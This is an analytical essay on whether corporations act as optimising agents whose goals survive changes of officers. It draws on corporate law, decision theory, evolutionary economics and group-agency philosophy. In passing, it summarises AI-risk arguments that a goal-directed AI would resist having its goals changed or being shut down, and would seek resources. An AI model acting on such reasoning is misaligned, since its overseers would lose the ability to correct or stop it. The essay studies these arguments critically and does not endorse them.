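# Are corporations optimising agents whose goals outlast their officers?

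## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, run it and work for it. It owns property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, and it continues when its members change. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) regard the corporation as an artificial agent that already exists, one that people built, that can do things no single person can, and that pursues profit whoever is in charge. Others hold that a corporation has no goals of its own, and that its behaviour reflects the goals of the people who control it or the constraints that owners and markets place on them.

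The disagreement matters for AI because a well-known family of arguments runs from the premise that a system is an agent to the conclusion that it is dangerous. We have decades of evidence about corporations, which are large artificial systems that may or may not be agents. Whether they are depends on what "agent" and "goal" mean, and writers use both words in several senses.

### Who owns, directs and runs a corporation

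Corporate law differs between countries and between American states. Delaware's is the usual example because two-thirds of publicly traded US companies incorporate there, according to an undated count in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, a teaching text for law students. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* grants every corporation "perpetual succession by its corporate name" unless its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, sets a limited term. Perpetual succession means that the same legal person continues while shareholders sell, directors retire and officers die. A loan that a chief executive signs in one decade still binds the corporation in the next. A Delaware corporation may also insure the lives of its directors, officers and employees for its own benefit.

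Shareholders elect the board of directors, but Delaware law gives the board full power over management (Open Casebook, *DGCL Sec. 141*). Shareholders who dislike a decision generally have to replace the directors who made it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually do so without giving a reason, although by default they need cause if the directors serve staggered terms.

The board consists of one or more human beings and directs the business or supervises those who do. It ordinarily appoints the officers, senior executives such as the chief executive and finance chief, who run the corporation from day to day and give orders to the staff. Under the Delaware Code, the bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) and the board determine the officers' titles, duties and terms. When an officer dies or resigns, the board fills the vacancy unless the bylaws prescribe another way. A failure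 to elect any officers "shall not dissolve or otherwise affect the corporation".

The corporation therefore legally outlasts its officers, but its objective, meaning whatever its choices tend to bring about, may not. Its name, bank account and debts can pass intact to people who use them for something quite different. Evidence is needed to determine how far charters and duties to shareholders prevent this.

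### What "agent" means

Agency comes in degrees, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale. One objection is that software cannot have goals because the goals belong to its human operator. Levine, a mathematician, accepts this for calculators and compilers, but for AI agents he recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The same objection can be raised about corporations, with the officers in the operator's place. It can be answered the same way: we have reason to ascribe a goal to a corporation if doing so predicts its conduct better than its officers' goals do.

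In the weakest sense, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome, whatever happens inside it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article that proposes a corporate form for AI systems, uses "agent" in this way. It defines agents by complex behaviour that tends to bring about particular states of affairs, and does not claim that they feel anything when they fail. A thermostat comes close to qualifying, and a person and a tool, taken together as one system, do qualify. A firm of ten thousand people could qualify even if none of them had the firm's outcome in mind.

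Behaviour alone can mislead an observer, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by having a language model cross a grid of open squares and walls to reach a goal square. Its moves were further from optimal in grids that were larger or had denser walls, which on its own might look like a weakening goal. Yet its performance did not differ significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grids, which leaves the difficulty the same. They also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Similarly, a firm that misses its profit target may be pursuing profit badly, or it may be pursuing something else.

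In a stronger sense of agency, a system must represent its goal and use that representation to compare plans. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition of treating a belief as a system's picture of how the world is, and a desire as its picture of how the world should become, or as a ranking of the ways it might turn out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes a system with no such desires, which keeps a house tidy through a huge number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would work well enough in familiar conditions, but no part of it evaluates tidiness, so we should not expect it to discover a new way of tidying or to cope in novel circumstances. Some firms may likewise run on routines that happen to make money, while in others managers rank projects against a written target.

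Systems also differ in how firmly they hold the goals they represent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places systems that only react at the bottom of its scale, those that can restate a goal but are easily redirected higher, and those that keep their goals through distractions and moderate disturbances higher still. A new chief executive is a moderate disturbance for a corporation.

Researchers can look for represented goals directly. Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's internal activity and recovered a coarse map of the grid, with approximate cues to the positions of the model and the goal. The corporate counterpart is paperwork, some of which exists because Delaware law requires an officer to record the proceedings of shareholders' and directors' meetings. Minutes are easier to read than a neural network, but the people who write them know that a court may read them and may be guarded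 as a result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt both approaches and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the question about corporations becomes which description predicts best, and evidence can still settle much of that.

### Expected utility and the money pump

The strongest sense of "optimising agent" in common use is the expected-utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard procedure: assign a value to every outcome, assign each outcome a probability for each available action, and always take the action with the highest average value. A firm that valued only dollars, and valued every dollar equally, would choose an even chance of $10 million or nothing over a certain $4 million, because the gamble is worth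 $5 million on average.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern "lotteries", which are outcomes with probabilities attached:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
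- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any probability p between 0 and 1 it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy them is the money pump, a series of trades that takes all the money of anyone who does not. AI Impacts imagines someone who violates transitivity by preferring an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and $3, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, which leaves her with the apple and $2.70. After ten such rounds she has the apple and no money.

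Many writers on AI risk generalise from such cases. They cite "coherence theorems", according to which an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies and will therefore be expected-utility maximisers.

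The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and the money pumps that might supply the missing argument rest on assumptions that an agent can reject. The weak point is completeness, which rules out what the essay calls preferential gaps. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between them, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, just as it would decide her choice between two pots of ten dollars each. She therefore has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

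A trader could try to exploit her. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar through trades that never went against her preferences. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album at the second step. If she knows in advance what trades she will be offered, and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never requires her to act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise finds the coherence arguments weaker than writers on AI alignment have often assumed. A board that will not rank a higher dividend against keeping its home-town plant open could follow the same policy, and nobody could then take the company's money by exploiting the missing ranking.

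AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* relates an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour, even a creature's twitching on the ground, maximises some utility function. The claim that a corporation maximises something is therefore true of every corporation and uninformative. An informative claim has to name the outcome, such as profit, before anyone looks at the corporation's behaviour.

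AI Impacts nevertheless defends the more modest conclusion that incoherence is wasteful and so creates some pressure towards coherence. Its example is a company that cycles through three chief executives who value everything differently, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its central business the next. The pressure works only if someone can detect the inconsistency, has reason to care about the loss, and can change the preferences that cause it. A board can sometimes do all this by choosing the next chief executive carefully. But AI Impacts accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

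### What the risk arguments take from agency

Grace outlines the basic argument for catastrophic risk from AI: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and such systems could take control of the future. Agency matters to this argument largely because of instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any other purpose, such as money, power or survival. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it.

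Goal preservation follows by similar reasoning. An agent that values one outcome can expect less of it if someone changes the agent to value another, so it has a reason to resist the change. It has much the same reason to resist being shut down.

Grace points out that these conclusions do not follow from every kind of goal-directedness. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. A thermostat adjusts the heating. Something much nearer to a utility maximiser, given the same target of 68 degrees Fahrenheit, might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to pay for it all. Exact maximisation requires more computation than any physical system can perform, so real systems fall short of it by varying amounts. A corporation could be goal-directed in the behavioural sense and still lend the risk argument little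 support. (Grace also runs the argument with corporations in place of AI, to suggest that it proves too much.)

Whether a system steers towards an outcome (agency) is a separate question from how much it can do (capability). A corner shop whose owner thinks only of profit has a clear objective and very little power, while a translation program can outperform most people at its task without trying to bring anything about. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Everitt and others (2025) that measured goal-directedness in language models relative to each model's capability and found it distinct from performance. A corporation's ability to design an airliner, which no employee could do alone, is evidence of capability, but it leaves open whether the corporation has a goal and whose goal it is.

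### Three senses of "goal"

People who disagree about a corporation's goals are often looking at different evidence. Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes three kinds of goals in *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about advanced AI. Internally represented goals are the criteria a system applies when it explicitly evaluates plans; in a corporation they appear in the mission statement, company-wide memos and codes of conduct. Behavioural goals are the ones that best describe what the system does. Externally presented goals are the ones it reports to outsiders.

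The goal a corporation presents, the goal it represents internally and the goal its behaviour suggests can coincide. Kokotajlo supposes a corporation that does work towards its humanitarian mission, then asks what happens if the market mainly rewards profit and good publicity. One possibility is that the directors and senior officers privately agree that they no longer pursue the mission, but keep the statement for legal and public-relations reasons. In an invented example where all three goals differ, a drug company tells the public that it exists to supply cheap medicines to poor countries. Its board has privately dropped that aim and now judges plans by their effect on profit over ten years. Its managers, whose bonuses depend on quarterly sales, cut research and push whatever sells by the end of March, so the company, judged by its behaviour, pursues short-run sales.

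A company can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. Kokotajlo also describes a company that grows tenfold, mostly by hiring for product management, government affairs, communications and legal work. Everyone still justifies decisions by the mission, and the mission's words still mean what they did. But the company has gained momentum towards making products, making money and lobbying, and unusual proposals for serving the mission rarely succeed. Because this drift can happen under the same officers, it is harder to credit or blame a new chief executive for a change in objective.

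Goals may also depend on circumstances. Another of Kokotajlo's examples is a corporation that basically maximises profit, but whose people would turn it over to disaster relief if a disaster struck visibly around them. It doesn't donate profits to distant disasters or prepare for a local one, as a company that always weighed relief against profit would. Someone who watched it trade for years in ordinary conditions would see it pursue only profit.

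### Three tests

To count as optimising, a corporation must make choices that favour an outcome named in advance, across a range of circumstances, more consistently than habit or chance would explain. Nobody inside it needs to be calculating. As-if optimisation, behaviour that matches what an optimiser would do, is enough for the behavioural sense of agency, but the stronger senses require evidence about how the corporation compares its plans. Poor results do not show that a corporation fails to optimise unless it could have done better.

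Whether a corporation's objective survives a change of officers depends on whether its choices tend to bring about the same results afterwards as before, not on whether it keeps its name or mission statement. If the results do persist, the objective may belong to the organisation itself, but it is also possible that the same controlling shareholder chose both chief executives, or that competitors left neither of them much choice.

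The third test is whether the corporation defends that objective, meaning that it acts to prevent the objective from being changed and ideally gives something up to do so. Slowness to change is weaker evidence, because large organisations are slow to change almost anything. An officer who fights dismissal may be protecting a salary and have no interest in what the corporation pursues. A system can pass the other two tests and fail this one. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at its set temperature even after the house is sold, but it does nothing to stop the new owner from changing the setting.

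## The view that competition sets the goal and officers are replaceable

People who describe corporations as artificial agents often argue that competition determines what a corporation pursues, and that officers who don't serve that goal lose their jobs. Science-fiction writers have done much to spread the idea. Economists have worked on a more careful version since 1950, and it supports a narrower conclusion.

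### People as parts of a machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the comparison before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) argued that an organisation which uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood. He counted armies, government bureaus and corporations among such machines, and feared that they would carry out instructions too literally, as in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, where a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. But he thought the danger of machines came from what people make of them, so in his account the purpose still comes from people.

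The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) went further and attributed goals to the corporation itself. His paper *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A corporation stores knowledge in databases, memos and above all its employees' heads, draws conclusions through its business processes, and acts on its plans. But the definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, so meeting it establishes little.

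Kuipers has a better argument about independence, which he regards as a matter of degree. A tiny corporation's agency is indistinguishable from its founder's, but Apple was able to dismiss its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it could not have done if the two had been one agent. More generally, Kuipers holds that chief executives keep their jobs only while others see their actions as consistent with the corporation's goals, and that checks and balances are fairly good at stopping any one person from substantially changing its priorities.

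Jobs's dismissal shows that Apple was something other than Jobs, but it doesn't show what Apple was pursuing. Kuipers accepts that one could describe the episode as a political contest among senior managers, but he regards such a contest as how a corporation decides, much as competing signals among neurons settle what a brain does. Both descriptions fit the facts. To choose between them, we would need to know whether managers with different ambitions would have made the same decision.

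The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang turned the comparison against the technology industry. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he argued that the industry's capitalists, in imagining a superintelligent AI, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). He compared companies that pursue market share and nothing else with an AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields. He called on companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and reconsider their priorities, as individuals often do (reproduced in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend*, 2017). His remedy assumes that companies are free to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition dictates what they pursue.

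A writer for Boing Boing (2017) stated this view without qualification and named Chiang and the novelist Charles Stross as fellow supporters. He described corporations as "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build machines to optimise for one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Stross states the view more cautiously.

### Stross's argument step by step

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their development to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain set up a public register of companies.

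Stross says each corporation has an overt goal, such as making electric vehicles, brewing beer or selling life insurance, but also needs revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. Money is therefore an instrumental goal for all of them, as vital as breathing is to mammals. He compares their pursuit of money to the behaviour of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose single, unalterable goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips.

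Stross says a corporation keeps employees only as long as they can do their assigned tasks, and can replace them much as a body replaces its cells. Chief executives can bend a corporation to their personal desires to some extent, but even they lose their jobs if they damage it. His example is the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had dismissed him a couple of months before the talk.

A corporation's need for money is weak evidence that it maximises money. Mammals must breathe, but they do not breathe as much as they can. A brewery that has to earn enough to stay open could devote the rest of its effort to better beer, or to its chief executive's racing team. Stross also says in one passage that corporations maximise revenue and in another that they maximise shareholders' returns. These goals can conflict, because a firm can raise its revenue by selling below cost and ruin its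 shareholders.

Near the middle of the talk, Stross concedes that existing corporations, unlike the imaginary maximiser, have several agendas: the overt goal, profit, expansion into new areas, and the desires of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". If the officers' desires are among the things a corporation serves, a change of officers changes part of what it pursues, and the size of that part depends on how much room competition leaves them.

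### Selection without motive

Economists had been studying that pressure for decades. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began with a problem in the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit than a safer plan but also a greater spread, so that it could bring larger gains or larger losses. A manager may prefer one plan to the other, but neither can be identified as the one that maximises profit.

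Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore looked at results instead of motives. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only those on that road are still travelling. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations move to another road, travellers stranded on that road can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has chosen a new route.

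The same reasoning yields predictions about firms. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Costs rise less for firms that already used less labour per unit of capital, so those firms are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm will therefore use less labour per unit of capital than the average firm did before, even if no firm has changed its methods.

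Alchian argued that firms survive by making a profit, which requires them to do better than their actual competitors but not to maximise anything. Similarly, the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". He also argued that a long life doesn't prove skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. A century-old company might owe its age to the same kind of luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started when it did.

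In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that a business whose conduct happens to match the rational, informed maximisation of returns will prosper and gain resources with which to expand (quoted at length in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). Any other business will tend to lose resources, and can survive only if someone supplies more from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they were maximisers, however their managers actually reach decisions. This goes well beyond Alchian's claim about positive profits. Stephen Enke had already argued in 1951 that active competition leaves only firms that have almost or completely optimised. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) notes that he excepted isolated monopolies.

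Economists still disagree about what Alchian's article supports. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists value it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the maximisation principle. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, emphasise that Alchian's firms do not and cannot act as rational maximisers, even though economists can model them as if they did.

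Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) showed that limited budgets can shape behaviour even before any competitor has gone out of business. Suppose households with $100 each choose at random among the combinations of apples and bread that cost exactly that much. When an apple costs $1, they buy 50 apples on average. If the price doubles, no household can afford more than 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand drops as it would among careful shoppers, though nobody has thought about the price. Similarly, if a firm with a limited budget faces more expensive inputs, it must buy less of something, whoever runs it and whatever they want.

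### How long selection takes

Selection of this kind can be slow. Suppose that two groups of firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn, and that one group earns 10% a year and the other 5%. After t years, the better group's share of all the capital is

1.10^t / (1.10^t + 1.05^t).

That comes to 56% after five years, 61% after ten and 72% after twenty. The share reaches 90% only after about 47 years, more than twice the lifespan Stross gives for a typical large American corporation today. If the weaker group earned 9% instead of 5%, the better one would hold 55% after twenty years.

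Meanwhile the weaker firms' capital, growing at 5% a year, reaches more than two and a half times its original size in twenty years. A chief executive who halved a firm's return in pursuit of some private aim could retire after a decade and still leave a larger firm than the one he took over.

Competition eliminates firms much faster when they make outright losses, since a firm that cannot pay its debts may close within months. It therefore enforces solvency quickly but profit maximisation slowly, if at all. When a profitable company dismisses a chief executive for earning too little profit, people, usually its directors, make that decision long before selection among firms could have had much effect. Stross's argument combines selection among firms with dismissal by directors. Weinstein's dismissal is evidence that boards sometimes remove harmful officers, but showing that competition made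 this board do so would take a further argument.

### What firms pass on

Sidney Winter, an economist who later did much to develop the selection argument, objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads. Natural selection changes a species because offspring inherit their parents' traits. If a firm made money last year by accident and does something different this year, its extra capital no longer funds the behaviour that earned it.

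If the two groups of firms exchange methods every year, each earns 10% one year and 5% the next. After twenty years, both have grown by the same amount and each still holds half the capital. The better methods earned more every year, but neither group kept them long enough to gain a lasting advantage.

Alchian's partial answer was imitation. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup or a customary advertising budget, and those that copy badly sometimes hit on an improvement. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Winter replied that if success does not come from conscious action, other firms cannot learn how to reproduce it. For example, a rival can see a shop's prices, but it may not be able to find out why the shop never runs out of stock, since even the shopkeeper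 may not know.

Richard Nelson and Winter offered a fuller answer in their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They proposed that the inherited trait is the routine, a regular way of doing things such as setting prices, hiring staff, reordering stock or deciding how much to spend on research. An organisation retains its routines largely by carrying them out. New employees learn them from colleagues, and when the firm opens another branch it tries to reproduce them there. Routines can therefore outlast the people who perform them, which gives selection a stable trait to act on.

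A profitable rule can survive in a firm after people there have forgotten the reason for it, and this is the best support the selection argument offers for the idea that a corporation's behaviour outlasts its officers. Suppose an insurer has long refused to cover houses on a flood plain. A new chief executive may never learn of the rule, and the underwriters who apply it may have forgotten the flood that prompted it, but it still protects the firm's profits.

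But a routine preserves a way of acting, not necessarily an objective. If engineers build a barrier that makes the flood plain safe, the insurer that follows its old rule will turn away good business. An insurer pursuing profit would notice and change the rule. A firm that just inherits routines is like Grace's house-tidying system, which has only reflexes. Nelson and Winter also allowed for routines that search for better routines. A firm with those could adapt, but whether it adapted towards profit would depend on how it judged which routines were better.

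### When markets fail to select maximisers

Even perfectly stable behaviour does not guarantee Friedman's result. Nelson and Winter obtained it, but in a model with fixed prices where every firm had access to the same technology. Blume and Easley explain that the same firm is then always the fittest, so its earnings grow fastest and it comes to dominate.

Blume and Easley removed the assumption of fixed prices. In their basic model, each firm has one owner and no access to outside finance. The owner receives the firm's revenue, consumes part of it and spends the rest on inputs for the next period. The firm turns that money into output by a fixed rule, which may or may not maximise profit.

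A firm's survival depends on the return on an extra dollar of investment multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the weight the owner gives to consumption in the next period compared with this one. If the result stays lower for one firm than for another by some constant proportion, the first firm's share of all retained earnings shrinks towards zero. So when the owners are equally patient, a profit maximiser with a consistently higher return drives out its rival, as Friedman expected.

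Unequal patience can reverse the result. Suppose an impatient owner has a discount factor of 0.90 and a firm that returns $1.10 on the dollar, while a patient owner has a factor of 0.95 and a firm that returns only $1.05. Multiplying each discount factor by the firm's return gives 0.99 for the impatient owner and 0.9975 for the patient one. If these numbers held indefinitely, the more profitable firm would dwindle relative to the other, because its owner takes out too much of what it earns.

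Another difficulty is that successful firms alter the prices of what they buy and sell as they expand, so a rule that was the most profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. Nelson and Winter had noticed this problem but had not worked out its consequences for the whole economy. Blume and Easley found that only profit maximisers remain if the economy settles, but they also constructed examples in which prices and output keep cycling or fluctuate chaotically. Their later survey adds that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

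Blume and Easley conclude that the argument is even less successful with capital markets, where investors can move their money to better firms, than without them. If every investor has accurate expectations, non-maximising firms never obtain funds, so there are none for selection to remove. If expectations differ, some investors may back badly run firms, and selection then depends on those investors eventually losing their money. They need not lose it when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on every possible future event. Overoptimistic investors may bid up the price of an asset until better-informed ones prefer to spend their money now, and the optimists' savings then grow faster.

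Risk creates a conflict between profit and survival. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied this in 1999, in a model that Blume and Easley summarise. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps a limited reserve and pays out any earnings above a certain level. Eventually a run of bad years exhausts the reserve, and the firm fails. A firm that hoarded its earnings could have a better chance of lasting, though it would serve its owners less well. Over the very long run, the companies that survive competition may therefore be those that hoard their earnings.

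These results refute the claim that competition must leave only profit maximisers, but because they come from models, they don't establish how often real markets behave in these ways. Selection for profit is most plausible where there are many rivals, firms keep the same methods, conditions are stable and owners are equally willing to reinvest.

### A pressure or an agent

Even if selection worked as well as Friedman hoped, it would still be a fact about a population of firms. In Alchian's example, the traffic as a whole is goal-directed in the behavioural sense because it reliably ends up where the petrol is, but no traveller would change course to find a petrol station. Competition may likewise push an industry towards profit while each firm in it does what it has always done. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process "robust agent-agnostic" if it runs regardless of who takes part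 in it, and competition of this kind depends no more on particular firms than on particular officers.

Stross makes this shift from the firm to the population in his longest example. He grants that the car industry in isolation is not a pure paperclip maximiser, and sees the outline of one only when he considers carmakers together with oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. He counts about one and a quarter million road deaths a year among its side effects. No board runs these industries together, and no document states a plan for them. The combination may have a direction, but it is a poor candidate for an agent that represents a goal and chooses between ways of reaching it.

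If competition is so severe that any chief executive would have to make the same decisions, the officers' personal goals do not matter. But then the corporation's goals do not matter either, because any other corporation in its position would also have to make those decisions or close. A corporation can pursue a goal of its own only when a patent, a monopoly or a large cash reserve gives it some slack. Its officers then have slack too, and Stross's concession about the driver's seat applies most strongly. Competition alone therefore cannot produce a corporation that pursues its own goal against the wishes of the people running it.

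Selection might give firms goals indirectly, by favouring firms that are agents, much as biological evolution produced animals that make plans without having a plan itself. Where conditions change often, a firm's fixed routines will eventually become unprofitable, while a firm that measures its profits and compares projects by their expected return can adjust. Kuipers suggests something similar when he says that Darwinian selection among corporations naturally leads to a survival drive. This hypothesis is reasonable, but selection can act only on the kinds of firm that already exist, and Dutta and Radner's result suggests that it may favour caution with cash over profit for the owners. A firm that acquired goals in this way would also need a way to hold them and act on them, which would have to lie in how its members reach decisions together.

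## The view that decision procedures give a corporation intentions of its own

When a board votes to close a factory, rules make the directors' votes count as the corporation's decision. Some philosophers argue that such rules make the corporation an agent in its own right. The rules can commit it to a judgment that most of its directors reject, which is hard to explain if a corporation's views are just those of the people who run it.

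### French's internal decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French started the modern debate with *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which assigns people to posts and levels of authority, and rules for which decisions count as the corporation's. His main example was an oil company deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. Junior executives write reports, lawyers give opinions, and three senior executives read the papers and vote. Because the company's rules authorise the vote, French held that we can correctly describe it either as three people voting or as the company deciding. If one of the three voted in favour because he was bribed, the bribe explains his vote but need not be the company's reason for joining.

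*Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral standing of corporations, connects French's account with a theory of action named after David Hume, in which an action is an event that a belief and a desire together cause and make sense of. If the oil company wants a higher uranium price and believes that a cartel will raise it, the company joins the cartel for a reason. French concluded that corporations are moral as well as legal persons, although he later gave up the original version of this view.

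In a thesis on French's view, Axeman asks what people mean when they blame large corporations. They may be trying to make the corporation accept legal liability or pay compensation, or they may really be blaming the people who made the decisions.

French anticipated the objection that a corporation's policies are only the current goals of its directors. He replied that basic policies are more stable than individuals' purposes, that companies usually make only minor changes to them, and that a radical change of policy creates a new corporation. This last claim makes it true by definition that a corporation's basic policies last as long as it does. If a tobacco company switched to making medicines, French would have to say that the old corporation had ended, even though its name, debts and legal identity continued. How stable policies are is an empirical question, and the oil company example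 doesn't help to answer it.

The example is also weak because a rule can make a vote count as the corporation's decision in law even if the corporation wants nothing that the voters do not want. When the sole owner and director of a small company signs a lease, her signature binds the company, and we learn nothing more by adding that the company intended to sign. In a better example, the corporation's view would differ from its members' views.

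### Three directors and a recall

Christian List and Philip Pettit supplied such examples and built a theory of group agents on them in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They took the basic puzzle from legal scholars, who had noticed it in courts with several judges, and gave it a general form in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

Suppose that a company's policy is to recall a product if and only if the product has a defect and the defect is dangerous. All three directors accept the policy. Adams thinks that the product has a dangerous defect. Baker thinks that it has the defect but that the defect is harmless. Clark agrees with Adams that such a defect is dangerous, but is not convinced that this product has it. They vote as follows:

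| | The product is defective | The defect is dangerous | Recall the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board follows the majority on every question, it concludes that the product is defective, that the defect is dangerous, and that there should be no recall, which contradicts its own policy. This happens because the first two majorities are made up of different people. Adams and Baker think the product is defective, and Adams and Clark think such a defect would be dangerous, but only Adams thinks both.

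List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A board can't always both follow the majority of its members on every question and keep its judgments consistent. One solution is a premise-based procedure, in which the directors vote only on the defect and the danger and then apply the policy to the results. The board then orders a recall, although two of its three directors think the policy doesn't call for one.

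Under a conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote on the recall itself and reject it. The board must then give up at least one of its majority findings to stay consistent, and the vote does not determine which. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) describes a further option of adopting whichever consistent set of answers departs least from the votes cast. Here that rule produces a tie, because adopting any one director's answers overrides four of the other directors' votes, and rejecting all three propositions overrides five.

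A group can even adopt a conclusion that nobody in it accepts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so under a premise-based procedure the group accepts the sacrifice.

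### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that any alternative to majority voting will also fail if it meets a few conditions that majority voting meets.

Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who must judge at least two propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete, meaning that she accepts every proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so she never accepts both, and deductively closed, so she accepts any proposition on the list that follows from others she accepts. A rule takes everyone's judgments and produces a set of judgments for the group. The conditions on the rule are:

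- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that such people might hold.
- Anonymity: the result depends on which judgments people hold, and not on who holds them. If two directors exchanged ballots, nothing would change.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

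List and Pettit showed that no rule satisfying all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The argument is short for a board of three. Let P be "the product is defective" and Q "the defect is dangerous". Suppose Adams and Baker accept P, Adams and Clark accept Q, and Baker and Clark accept "not both P and Q". Each proposition has exactly two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the board to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, deductive closure commits it to "P and Q" as well, and it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness commits it to "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected. No voting rule can therefore meet all these conditions.

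A board that wants consistent judgments must therefore give something up, and what it gives up affects how independent its judgments are of those of its members.

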